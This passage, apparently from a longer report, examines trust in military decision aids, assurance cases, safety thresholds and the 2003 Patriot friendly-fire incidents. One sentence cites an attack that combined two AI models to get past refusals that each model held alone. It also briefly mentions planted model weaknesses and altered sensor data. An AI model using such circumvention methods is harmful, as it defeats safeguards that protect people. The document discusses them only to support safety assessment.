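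*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, describes an older experiment that was closer to the convoy commander's problem. In it, 126 undergraduates had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bomb sites and enemy territory pointed to one route, but an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Like the Russian crew over Überlingen, the students had to choose between conflicting advice from a person and a machine.

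Students who saw the situation as riskier reported more trust in the officer, and students who found the task more demanding reported less trust in the map. Neither perception significantly affected the route they chose, and students did not choose the officer's route significantly more often than the map's. Each student made only one choice and rated their trust afterwards, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice. The workload questionnaire also performed poorly, because its items were not very consistent with one another.

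In a 2012 experiment with 40 participants, Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues point out that this experiment measured reliance, while theirs measured both trust and reliance, and that the human source in the 2012 experiment may have given inconsistent advice. These differences make it hard to say how risk affects the choice between a person and a machine.

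The two newer studies measured different effects of workload, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Busy students said they trusted the map less, while busy aviators accepted more prompts. An overloaded commander could easily trust her tablet less and still accept more of its advice, because she doesn't have time to check it. If her unit used only questionnaires, it would record falling trust and might conclude that over-reliance was unlikely when she had in fact stopped checking the advice.

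### How trust moves after successes and failures

Most trust questionnaires come at the end of an experiment. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 adults, with an average age of 23, to rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

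A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so one failure cancelled out roughly three successes. The same mistake by the aid also lowered trust more when it led participants to a wrong answer, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. Among participants who had first chosen correctly, trust fell by 5.0 points when they followed the aid's wrong advice and by 3.7 when they kept their own answer. Participants also gave the aid more credit when it corrected them than when it confirmed their own answer.

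By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. People can therefore learn from experience which aids deserve more trust, at least when the aids make mistakes often and people find out about each one immediately.

The convoy commander gets much worse feedback. If the tablet shows "threat" and she takes the detour, she doesn't learn whether the warning was right unless somebody inspects the road. If it shows "clear" and she takes the direct route, she finds out within hours, and the result is nearly always reassuring. With her usual aid, 855 of 860 such trips end safely, so she has about a 56% chance of completing 100 of them without an ambush.

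Now suppose the aid misses 20% of ambushes. A "clear" report then leaves an ambush risk of almost 1.2%, which is above her threshold, but she would still have a 31% chance of 100 safe trips. Her trust would probably grow with each safe trip, whichever aid she had. She can't learn from experience which aid she has before it matters, so somebody has to tell her.

### Telling users how often the aid is wrong

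In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. They simulated an aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting at their own side. It sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If there is no answer, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder is broken. The 24 participants used aids of differing reliability, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable each aid was. Those participants adjusted how readily they treated a target as hostile more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves.

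In this experiment, unlike in the aviators' simulator, people who trusted the aid more relied on it more. A simulation with twenty-four people can't establish how soldiers would behave, but it is the strongest evidence for disclosure discussed here.

The commander's decision can depend on which performance figure she receives. Suppose again that her aid misses half of the ambushes in blowing dust, instead of the usual 10%, and that dust doesn't change its false-alarm rate. Over 1,000 days at her usual base rate, it would give the right answer on 900 days in clear air and 880 in dust. A vendor could truthfully report that accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. But about one "clear" report in 170 would be wrong in clear air, compared with one in 35 in dust. With the second pair of figures, she would know to stop following "clear" reports when the dust rises. The display should therefore show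 the error rate for the answer on the screen under each condition, and staff should update these rates when the base rate changes.

Extra information can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs best counter automation bias when they make users think critically about an answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A picture of the disturbed earth that triggered a warning is probably better for the commander than a paragraph about how the software works, because she can judge the picture for herself.

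A more accurate aid can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. When an aid improves, users have fewer mistakes to catch, but they may catch a smaller share of them.

This is a reason to include failures in training. An instructor can show the commander a "clear" report for a road with a staged mine and let her find out what she missed. In an afternoon she could see more of the aid's misses than in several years of convoys. If the instructor stages only failures, though, she may trust the aid too little, since each failure counted for about three successes in Yang and colleagues' experiment. She also needs to know the true error rate. None of the experiments here tested this kind of training on soldiers, so its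 benefit is a reasonable guess that needs its own trial.

### Medics who hand over triage

In October 2025, British military medics took part in a trial in Colchester and at Brize Norton to find out when they would let an AI decide which casualties to treat first. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran it with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), using methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme. The programme studies difficult choices with no agreed right answer, on the premise that people will delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities.

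According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers first measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They tested whether the medic would treat an injured attacker or the attacker's victim first, and whether he would favour somebody from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. The researchers then set up an AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would delegate to that "medic". They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

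Dstl published this account in March 2026 without giving any results or the number of medics who took part. No results appear to have come out since.

American results from the same programme give some idea of what to expect. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that 64 participants from military medical roles, mostly combat medics, chose an AI matched to their own priorities over an unmatched baseline 85% of the time. That equals the target for the programme's second phase. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, gives that target as a rise from 60% to 85%.

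Participants had to pick one of the two systems, so the 85% could include medics who would not have used either one on a patient. Matching was also only weakly correlated with participants' trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for around 5% of the variation in trust.

Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, defines trust for this programme as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Willingness to delegate is closer to behaviour than feelings reported in a questionnaire, but it is still a statement about what somebody would do. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it planned to include a human professional for comparison and to hide whether each set of decisions came from a human or a machine. Hiding the source prevents prejudice against machines from affecting the answers, but the answers then can't show whether a medic would hand over casualties to a system he knew was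 an AI.

Treating willingness to delegate as a measure of success has a more basic problem. A medic may prefer an AI that decides as he does, but that AI may also share his mistakes, leaving him without an independent second opinion when he is wrong. An army also should not copy every priority a medic holds. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An AI that learned a medic's preference for his own unit, and applied it to casualties with unequal injuries, would break that rule, and the medic might trust it more as a result. These trials can show what makes people delegate a decision, but judging whether they should delegate it requires other evidence.

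### Recording reliance in an exercise

An army can test whether its officers rely on an aid appropriately by using the method of the aircraft and picture experiments. The testers stage the situation, so they know the right answer. The officer records her own judgement, sees the aid's advice and then makes her final decision.

Suppose a commander judges 100 staged roads, seeing the aid's advice on each only after she has given her own answer, and they disagree on 20. The aid is right on 14 of those, and she changes her mind on seven, so she rejects correct advice half of the time. The aid is wrong on the other six, and she changes her mind on two, so she accepts wrong advice a third of the time. The 80 roads on which they agreed don't show whose judgement she prefers, so including them in the totals, as Kahn and colleagues seem to have done, would distort both rates.

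Two out of six is also far too small a sample for a firm conclusion. Testers would need to stage many more of the aid's mistakes, across many commanders, and report the results separately for dust, darkness and any other condition that changes the aid's accuracy. They should also record each commander's workload, because a rate measured in a quiet tent may not hold when the commander is listening to three radios.

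Asking the commander for a judgement before she sees the tablet makes her think first, which probably reduces over-reliance. But if she won't have to do this in service, the exercise will make her look more careful than she is. Testers can check for this by showing a second group of commanders the advice immediately and comparing how often each group ends up on a mined road. The second group also lets testers study errors of omission, in which the aid shows no warning and the commander doesn't look for danger herself. The West Point experiment could not detect these errors because its participants always committed to an answer first.

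### Whether laboratory results hold in combat

None of these experiments took place in combat, and the participants had very little to lose. Cadets suffered no harm if they misidentified an aircraft, and they received bonus points simply for completing the survey. The aids also failed much more often than any army would accept. At West Point, half of the advice was wrong, so on a question with two possible answers it was no better than guessing. Sessions lasted at most two hours, whereas a commander may use the same aid for months and rarely see it fail.

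It isn't clear whether danger would make an officer rely on a decision aid more or less. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If the officials' account of the Minab strike is right, CENTCOM staff made the opposite error and accepted information that was wrong.

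Laboratory volunteers also don't have superiors to answer to. Kahn and colleagues point out that a standing procedure could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Commanders can feel pressure to do so even without a written order. A commander who follows a "clear" report into an ambush can blame the tablet, while one who ignores a "threat" warning and loses a truck will have to justify her decision. None of the experiments measured this pressure, which could easily have more influence than the individual habits they did measure.

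Some findings are still likely to carry over. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which failures also changed trust more than successes did. Stated trust was also a poor guide to behaviour in two very different groups. The students' trust shifted with perceived risk and workload, but their choice of route did not change significantly. Among the experienced pilots, trust did not predict use. McVay and colleagues report that participants' priorities, measured at a desk, predicted their behaviour in a less scripted virtual-reality emergency, but they don't say how strongly.

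The objection does apply to the percentages, so nobody should put the cadets' 8.3% into a calculation about convoys. An army has good reason to measure its own rates instead of borrowing them from published studies, first in hard exercises with tired crews and then in operations. Operational records can't show whether a warning was right when the convoy took the detour, so engineers would have to search a random sample of the roads that convoys avoided.

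## The assurance case: claims, evidence and limits of use

Staged ambushes, exercises with commanders and inspections of avoided roads each provide part of the evidence an army needs before its convoys rely on the aid. Engineers combine this evidence in an assurance case, where they must argue that it supports a stated claim about the aid. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that this argument is the weak point. They studied agentic AI, which pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources, but simpler aids can have the same weakness.

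Suppose the convoy aid catches all 29 ambushes that testers stage on a training ground in June. The evidence may be sound, and the claim that the aid will catch at least 90% of ambushes on the supply road in November is clear. To support the claim with this evidence, somebody still has to argue that the mines, weather and software in November will be like those in June.

### Preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance

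In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out a process for building such a case. They work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Everything in the case supports one top-level claim, that throughout its life the system will do what its users need and will not create unacceptable risks, as long as they use it within its defined scope. They count damage to the mission as a harm, so an aid that sent every convoy on the detour would fail even if nobody hit a mine.

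In the first phase, the developers prepare for assurance. For the convoy aid, the eight steps would be roughly these:

1. Open an assurance plan with objectives, resources and a timetable.
2. Describe the need, which is to get blood and ammunition to the outpost along roads that the enemy mines.
3. Document the aid, its expected use and its scope, including foreseeable misuse, such as a foot patrol borrowing the tablet.
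4. Identify the AI components, their data and the points where people interact with them.
5. Write the top-level claim and the smaller claims that support it.
6. Decide what evidence each claim needs, and how people will review and accept the case.
7. Assign the work, the schedule and the money.
8. Write the rules for monitoring, updates and incidents after the aid enters service.

Because the developers choose the claims and the required evidence before testing, it is harder for them to lower the standard when results disappoint.

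In the second phase, they establish assurance by repeatedly planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results, fixing what went wrong and checking that the fix worked. If the detector mistakes tyre tracks for disturbed earth, engineers retrain it and test it again. They use early rounds to find problems and later ones to test the aid in realistic conditions. The phase ends when the people named in the plan have reviewed the case and accepted the top-level claim. A system counts as "assured" under the framework only after that decision, so assurance can't be determined from the software alone.

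The third phase, maintaining assurance, lasts until the army retires the aid. Staff monitor the aid's performance, collect complaints from drivers, track which version is on which tablet, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. They may have to return to an earlier phase as a result of any of this work.

Kapusta and colleagues describe each step of the proposed framework only briefly, give no worked example and acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

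### A claim tree for the convoy aid

Nobody can test the top-level claim directly, so engineers build a claim tree, dividing the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to have its own evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses a claim tree for an AI-enabled digital twin, a computer replica of the UK airspace that aircraft cross between airports. The paper also records the assumptions behind the claims so that reviewers can challenge them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim name the software version, the tasks, the operating conditions and who has authority over what.

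The claim for the convoy aid might be limited to version 4 of the software, used by trained commanders on the province's gravel roads, in clear air, with drone images less than six hours old. The claim would be that, under those conditions, the chance of an ambush after a "clear" report stays below 1% and the aid reports "clear" often enough to be worth carrying. The table gives five supporting claims, each with a possible defeater (a reason to doubt the claim or the evidence for it).

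| Supporting claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The aid misses at most 10% of ambushes and gives false alarms on at most 10% of safe days | Staged ambushes and safe roads, with results counted separately for each condition | The testers buried their mines differently from the enemy |
| Commanders notice the aid's errors in time to recover | Exercises with wrong advice and a realistic workload | Commanders knew that the exercise would include wrong advice |
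| Nobody has altered the software or data without permission | Digital signatures, provenance records and attempted break-ins | The enemy has stolen the key that the army uses to sign updates |
| The aid withdraws its "clear" report when it loses the data behind it | Trials in which testers cut or slow each link | A relay stamps old images with the time at which it forwarded them |
| Staff detect a change in performance before many convoys rely on it | Repeated tests with recently found mines, and comparison with a stored copy of the aid | The enemy changes his mines more often than staff repeat the tests |

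The claim about recovery requires evidence that commanders can act on their doubts in time. A commander who sees fresh earth at the third bend needs enough room to turn her trucks around. Testers should count the convoys that stopped in time rather than rely on officers' recollections, because officers who learn that the advice was wrong may remember being suspicious even if they weren't.

A slow link may be more dangerous than a broken one because a broken link is easier to notice. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) discuss a hypothetical decision aid whose data arrive with different delays, so its recommendation combines information from different times. The convoy aid could combine a vibration reading from a minute ago with a drone image from yesterday and display the result as a current map.

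The last claim in the table is hard to support. Suppose a convoy runs every day, 5% of runs face an ambush, and the aid's miss rate jumps from 10% to 50%. The chance of a whole month passing without a missed ambush is still 47%, so staff can't rely on losses to reveal the problem promptly. Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and feeding it a sample of live data. If its outputs differ from those of the aid in the field, the aid has changed. This method can catch changes that version control misses, such as when an aid stores its own inferences alongside its observations and later treats both as facts. But it won't reveal that the enemy has switched to plastic mines, because both copies would miss them.

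Five well-supported claims also give less confidence as a set than individually. If an assessor gives each claim a 95% chance of being true, and her doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all five are true is 77%. She would need to be about 99% sure of each to be 95% sure of all five. Her doubts may well be related, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for this. If one contractor made the dummy mines for both the original trials and the repeat tests, a badly made dummy would undermine the evidence in two rows of the table.

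### Why three approvals can add up to an unsafe aid

Armies already review safety, cybersecurity and performance, but usually through separate offices. Imagine that a team from each office examines the convoy aid. The security team tries to break into the tablet and fails. The safety team likes that the tablet keeps the last map on screen when it loses contact, so the driver always has a map. The performance team stages 29 ambushes with every link working, and the aid detects them all. Each team approves it. Then the enemy jams the drone's radio and lays a mine, while the tablet still shows "clear" from two hours earlier. The danger comes from a combination of jamming, a stored map and a commander who doesn't check how old the map is, and no team was responsible for testing that combination.

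Kapusta and colleagues describe a similar gap for robots. Penetration testers may look for familiar software weaknesses without checking whether slightly altered sensor data can cause the AI model to make mistakes. A safety board may confirm that the mechanical parts are reliable without realising that the same altered data could make the robot move dangerously. The offices also use different words, so one may not recognise its own problem in another's report. Security staff look for "threats" and "exploits", safety engineers for "hazards" and "mishaps", and lawyers for breaches of a directive.

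The same thing can happen between pieces of software. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three AI agents. Each produces a valid plan, but the plans assume different timetables. Their paper also cites an experiment in which two AI models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests when used alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time when using them together. That was a deliberate attack and involved no military planning system, but it shows that approval of each part can be weak evidence that the whole system is safe.

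A shared assurance case should help because the teams have to write down what they assume about one another's work. For example, the assumption that the commander will notice that the map is old becomes a claim that needs evidence. Kapusta and colleagues also expect a shared case to save time, since developers would no longer repeat tests to satisfy several offices. Both benefits are plausible, but they don't test either in their paper.

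### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

A long and tidy assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses the crash as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when engineers try only to prove a claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that real cases often have incomplete, inconsistent or unsound arguments, though the Nimrod may have been an extreme example.

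The usual remedy is to look for defeaters deliberately. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends this because the people who judge a case are fallible and prone to the same bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, a case remains incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt.

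One possible defeater is that the testers' mines differ from the enemy's. Engineers could check by comparing the test mines with those that clearance teams dug up in the past month. If they match, the defeater is refuted. But if one mine in five is a new type and the aid misses half of those, its overall miss rate rises from 10% to 18%, and the risk after a "clear" report rises from 0.58% to just over 1%. That is slightly above the commander's threshold, so the top claim is false. The army can then retrain the detector, exclude areas where the new mines have appeared, or ask somebody with authority to accept the higher risk.

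Engineers can also search for defeaters just to appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of confidence scores that people can manipulate to look rigorous. A developer might list "the tablet's battery may run out", dismiss it by packing a spare, and count this as one more doubt resolved. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how serious each defeater is and the reason for including or dismissing it. The best people to propose defeaters are probably those who gain nothing if the aid passes, such as mine-clearance crews and drivers.

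### Operating scope as a condition of assurance

The aid may still work outside its operating scope, but the evidence does not cover that use, so the commander no longer has grounds for relying on it.

Makers of automated cars define this kind of scope by weather, road type and speed. Richard and colleagues doubt that armies can easily copy the method, because a battlefield is contested and its conditions are much harder to specify. The commander can see blowing dust, and a well-designed tablet can check the age of its images, but neither can check whether the enemy still uses the tactics that testers imitated. Intelligence staff have to judge that and tell her when the answer changes.

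People also widen a tool's scope of use without noticing. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep". Their example is Maven, a video tool that operators experimented with and came to use for targeting. A review of the original use would not cover the later one. For the convoy aid, the change could be as small as a commander using a "clear" report to choose where to park overnight. Testers measured the risk of driving past a place in a few minutes, not the risk of staying there for eight hours.

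Assaad and Williams recommend that reviewers decide in advance which events require a new assessment. For the convoy aid, these might include a new software version, a new type of mine, a new drone, or a request to use the aid for anything other than choosing a route. The list can't cover everything, but it means the person who wants to keep using the aid doesn't also decide whether a change matters.

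### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Kapusta and colleagues do not set a required level of performance or a maximum risk. They ask developers to define criteria that others can use to express their confidence, and to seek guidance from their own organisation. This flexibility makes sense for a framework that has to cover both spreadsheets and drones. But it could allow a supplier to test its aid first, find a 15% miss rate, and then propose 15% as acceptable.

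Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers should have no part in setting risk tolerances for military AI. They draw on the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave public institutions to decide whether people should bear it. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and judges to agree on the tolerances, though they accept that this can take decades.

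Starr's numbers suggest that one limit won't fit everyone. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Suppose a convoy driver makes 100 trips a year, his commander always follows the aid, and each ambush kills one soldier in ten. The aid's missed ambushes alone would give the driver about a 5% chance of dying each year, 500 times Starr's limit. An army couldn't fight under a civilian limit, and the driver has at least accepted some danger as part of his job, unlike families who live beside the road or near a building on a target list.

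It seems reasonable to divide the decision according to who bears the risk. A government that answers to the public should set the limits on harm to civilians, within the laws of war. Senior commanders can set limits for their soldiers, and the convoy commander can decide within those limits whether tonight's blood delivery justifies the direct route. The developer should supply the measured error rates. Whoever sets a limit should do so before seeing the test results.

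### Can a general-purpose model meet a safety-critical threshold?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general-purpose models, such as large language models, don't belong in combat systems under the standards that engineers apply elsewhere. They illustrate those standards with Safety Integrity Levels, which classify a safety function by how often it may fail when needed. The right-hand column of the table below applies the zero-failure arithmetic to the upper limit of each level.

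| Level | How often it may fail when needed | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

They argue first that assurance must be for a specific use. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. A model's score on puzzles or general knowledge is therefore little evidence that it can identify a target. They add that these models do badly in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war, and that training for many tasks creates more ways to fail. Commercial models can also bring weaknesses from their supply chain into a military network.

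Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". To a safety engineer, safety means that a system doesn't harm people or its surroundings. AI companies often use the word for alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions, or for limits on dangerous capabilities. The meaning of "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Traditionally, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a risk limit for one stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* derives a target from the safety case, when the target should come first. They also criticise a company claim that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", which includes no number and no definition of catastrophe.

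The company documents date from 2023 to 2025, and companies revise them often, but the complaint about language is persuasive. An officer who reads that a model has a "safety case" could easily think somebody has tested it for his task, when the document may be about whether the model helps amateurs make weapons.

The claim that general-purpose models fall far below accepted thresholds has less support, because Khlaaf and Myers West offer no measurements. The Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven would support it, since 60% accuracy is well short of the 90% that Level 1 requires. But Maven is a collection of tools, and accuracy in identifying objects isn't quite the measure Level 1 uses. The human analysts, at 84%, would also have fallen short of Level 1. The claim also depends heavily on which level is required. The convoy aid, with a miss rate of 10%, is at the very bottom of Level 1, but it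 is still good enough for the commander's decision at her usual base rate.

Their case is much stronger at Levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone can't provide very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the critical parts work. Nobody has that understanding of a large language model. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, thinks the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military AI until somebody provides it. People who want to use the models sooner have three main replies.

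An army can narrow the task by giving a general-purpose model one small job, such as reading patrol reports and extracting the place, time and type of each sighting. Testers can then count its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, similarly want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods don't support broad claims about agentic systems, but that narrower claims remain possible if newer methods mature. Narrowing the task also meets Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for a specific use. It works when the job has right answers and users give the model only that job. It fails for a question such as whether to leave tonight or at dawn, which stays open-ended however narrowly it is worded. It also doesn't remove a weakness that an attacker planted in the model before the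 army bought it.

Separate software can check a model's proposal against fixed rules before the commander sees it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists claims of this type, in which safety holds only under stated constraints. For example, the software could block the convoy aid from showing "clear" when its newest image is more than six hours old. This works only for rules that a computer can check. The software couldn't enforce "never show 'clear' when there is a mine", because if it could tell whether there was a mine, the model would be unnecessary.

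The refusals can also increase harm. The aid normally shows "clear" on 860 days in 1,000, and following it causes 640 units of harm. Suppose the rule withholds 258 of those reports, and the commander takes the detour each time. If the withheld days are no more dangerous than the others, total harm rises to about 748. If they include four of the five missed ambushes, it falls to 498. The rule is therefore worth having only if the aid's mistakes are concentrated on the days when the rule applies, and testers can measure whether they are.

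**Comparison with unaided soldiers.** *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also describes arguments that a system is no worse than some baseline. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection goes too far if it rules out the comparison. A commander who must send a convoy tonight can't choose a perfect aid. If careful trials show that convoys with the tablet lose fewer people than convoys without it, a failed Level 2 test is a poor reason to leave the tablet behind.

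But the result depends on which harms are counted. The convoy aid reduces total harm, but it leads to five ambushes in 1,000 days that the detour would have avoided. Average losses also don't show when many units make the same mistake. A hundred tablets running the same software may all miss the same mine, whereas commanders working alone will miss different ones. An enemy who discovers this can attack many convoys in one night.

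Comparing error rates with and without the aid is least reliable when the aid lets people do more of something dangerous. Suppose a staff without software picks 100 targets and gets 5% of them wrong, which leads to five wrong strikes. With an aid, it picks 1,000 targets and gets 4% wrong, so the number of wrong strikes rises to 40 even though the error rate has fallen.

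## What changes when aids and people share a network

Even a strong assurance case for the convoy aid may cover only one tablet and the data that reach it. In service, the commander also receives reports from other units, whose aids may use the same drone, patrol notes and software as hers. Sharing can make weak evidence look strong and spread one component's mistake to many users. Engineers who test each aid alone will miss both problems.

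### Three reports or one

Suppose tablets in three units all show "clear" for the direct route. If each tablet uses its own sensors and their mistakes are unrelated, each report divides the odds of an ambush by nine. Together, the three reports reduce the odds from 1:19 to 1:13,851, a risk of about 0.007%. If all three tablets instead show the same drone's finding, the screens look the same as in the first case, but the second and third reports add no information. The risk stays at 0.58%, where the first report left it, which is about eighty times higher than with independent reports.

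At the usual base rate, the commander would make the same decision either way, because a single "clear" report already puts the risk below her 1% threshold. On a more dangerous road, the difference could change her decision.

| Source of the three "clear" reports | Risk at a 5% base rate | Risk at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors with unrelated mistakes | 0.007% | 0.03% |
| Three cameras that share a blind spot | 0.36% | 1.7% |
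| Three copies of one sensor's report | 0.58% | 2.7% |

With a 20% base rate of ambushes, she should take the direct route if the reports are independent and the detour if they are copies. If she mistakes copies for independent reports, she will think that about one convoy in 3,000 meets an ambush when the true figure is one in 37.

She can tell these cases apart only if each report carries its provenance, a record of the sensor, the time of the observation, and every program or person that handled the result afterwards. Fusion software can then identify three reports as coming from one drone flight and count them once. If a staff officer reads the map and types "route reported clear" into a message, the message doesn't carry that record.

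Reports can also travel back to their source. The commander forwards her tablet's "clear" to battalion headquarters, where another aid uses it in a wider assessment. An hour later her tablet receives the battalion's "clear" and treats it as new evidence. Her confidence could rise several times in an afternoon without anybody looking at the road again. When the origin of the "clear" reports is unknown, the safest rule is to assume that they all have the same one. Applied to independent warnings, the same rule would understate the danger, but at her usual base rate one warning is already enough for her to take the detour.

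Provenance doesn't solve the problem in the table's middle row. In that row, each camera is assumed to miss 10% of ambushes, and half of those misses involve mines buried too deep for any camera to see. The records would correctly show three separate cameras on separate flights, but the risk that all three miss an ambush is still about fifty times higher than if their errors were unrelated. A ground sensor that detects metal would help more than a fourth camera. An enemy may also forge the records, which is a problem for security assurance.

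### When one program's guess becomes another's data

Programs on a network also pass conclusions to one another. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, warns that information reaching a battlefield machine could contain other machines' mistaken observations or conclusions. Kott is describing a vision of future warfare and does not measure how often this happens, but a small example shows how it can happen even when every program works as designed.

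Suppose a planning program builds a long supply route from ten roads. The convoy aid has marked each road "clear", with a remaining ambush risk of 0.58%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one ambush along the route is about 5.7%, which is higher than the risk on the commander's direct route before she consults any aid. But the convoy aid sends only the word "clear" for each road, so the planning program marks the whole route "clear". Both programs could pass their own tests, because the error comes from leaving the risk figure out of the data sent between them.

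The first program should therefore send its estimate of the risk and the conditions under which that estimate holds. This helps only if the second program interprets the estimate correctly. A score of 0.9 from one detector may be the probability that a mine is present, while the same score from another may only measure how closely an image resembles a mine.

Missing data can cause the same kind of mistake. "No mine reported" may mean that a drone searched the road and found nothing, or that no drone flew. A program that treats both as good news handles an unsearched road as if a drone had found it clear.

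### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators at the control station of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software twice classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

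Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so there was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. As with the convoy aid's warnings, a rare error can account for a large share of the alarms when the real threat is also rare.

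The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had complied with their rules for self-defence.

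The same inquiry found faults in the network, the software, the crew's training and the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board of inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board suspected that the poor connection to headquarters had made the codes harder to get.

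The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The software also counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, which was weak evidence in that airspace. Suppose missiles never replied and one friendly aircraft in ten also failed to reply. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy ballistic missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and at that ratio a contact that did not reply would still be 400 times as likely to be friendly. Its flight path would have to be 400 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft to make the odds even.

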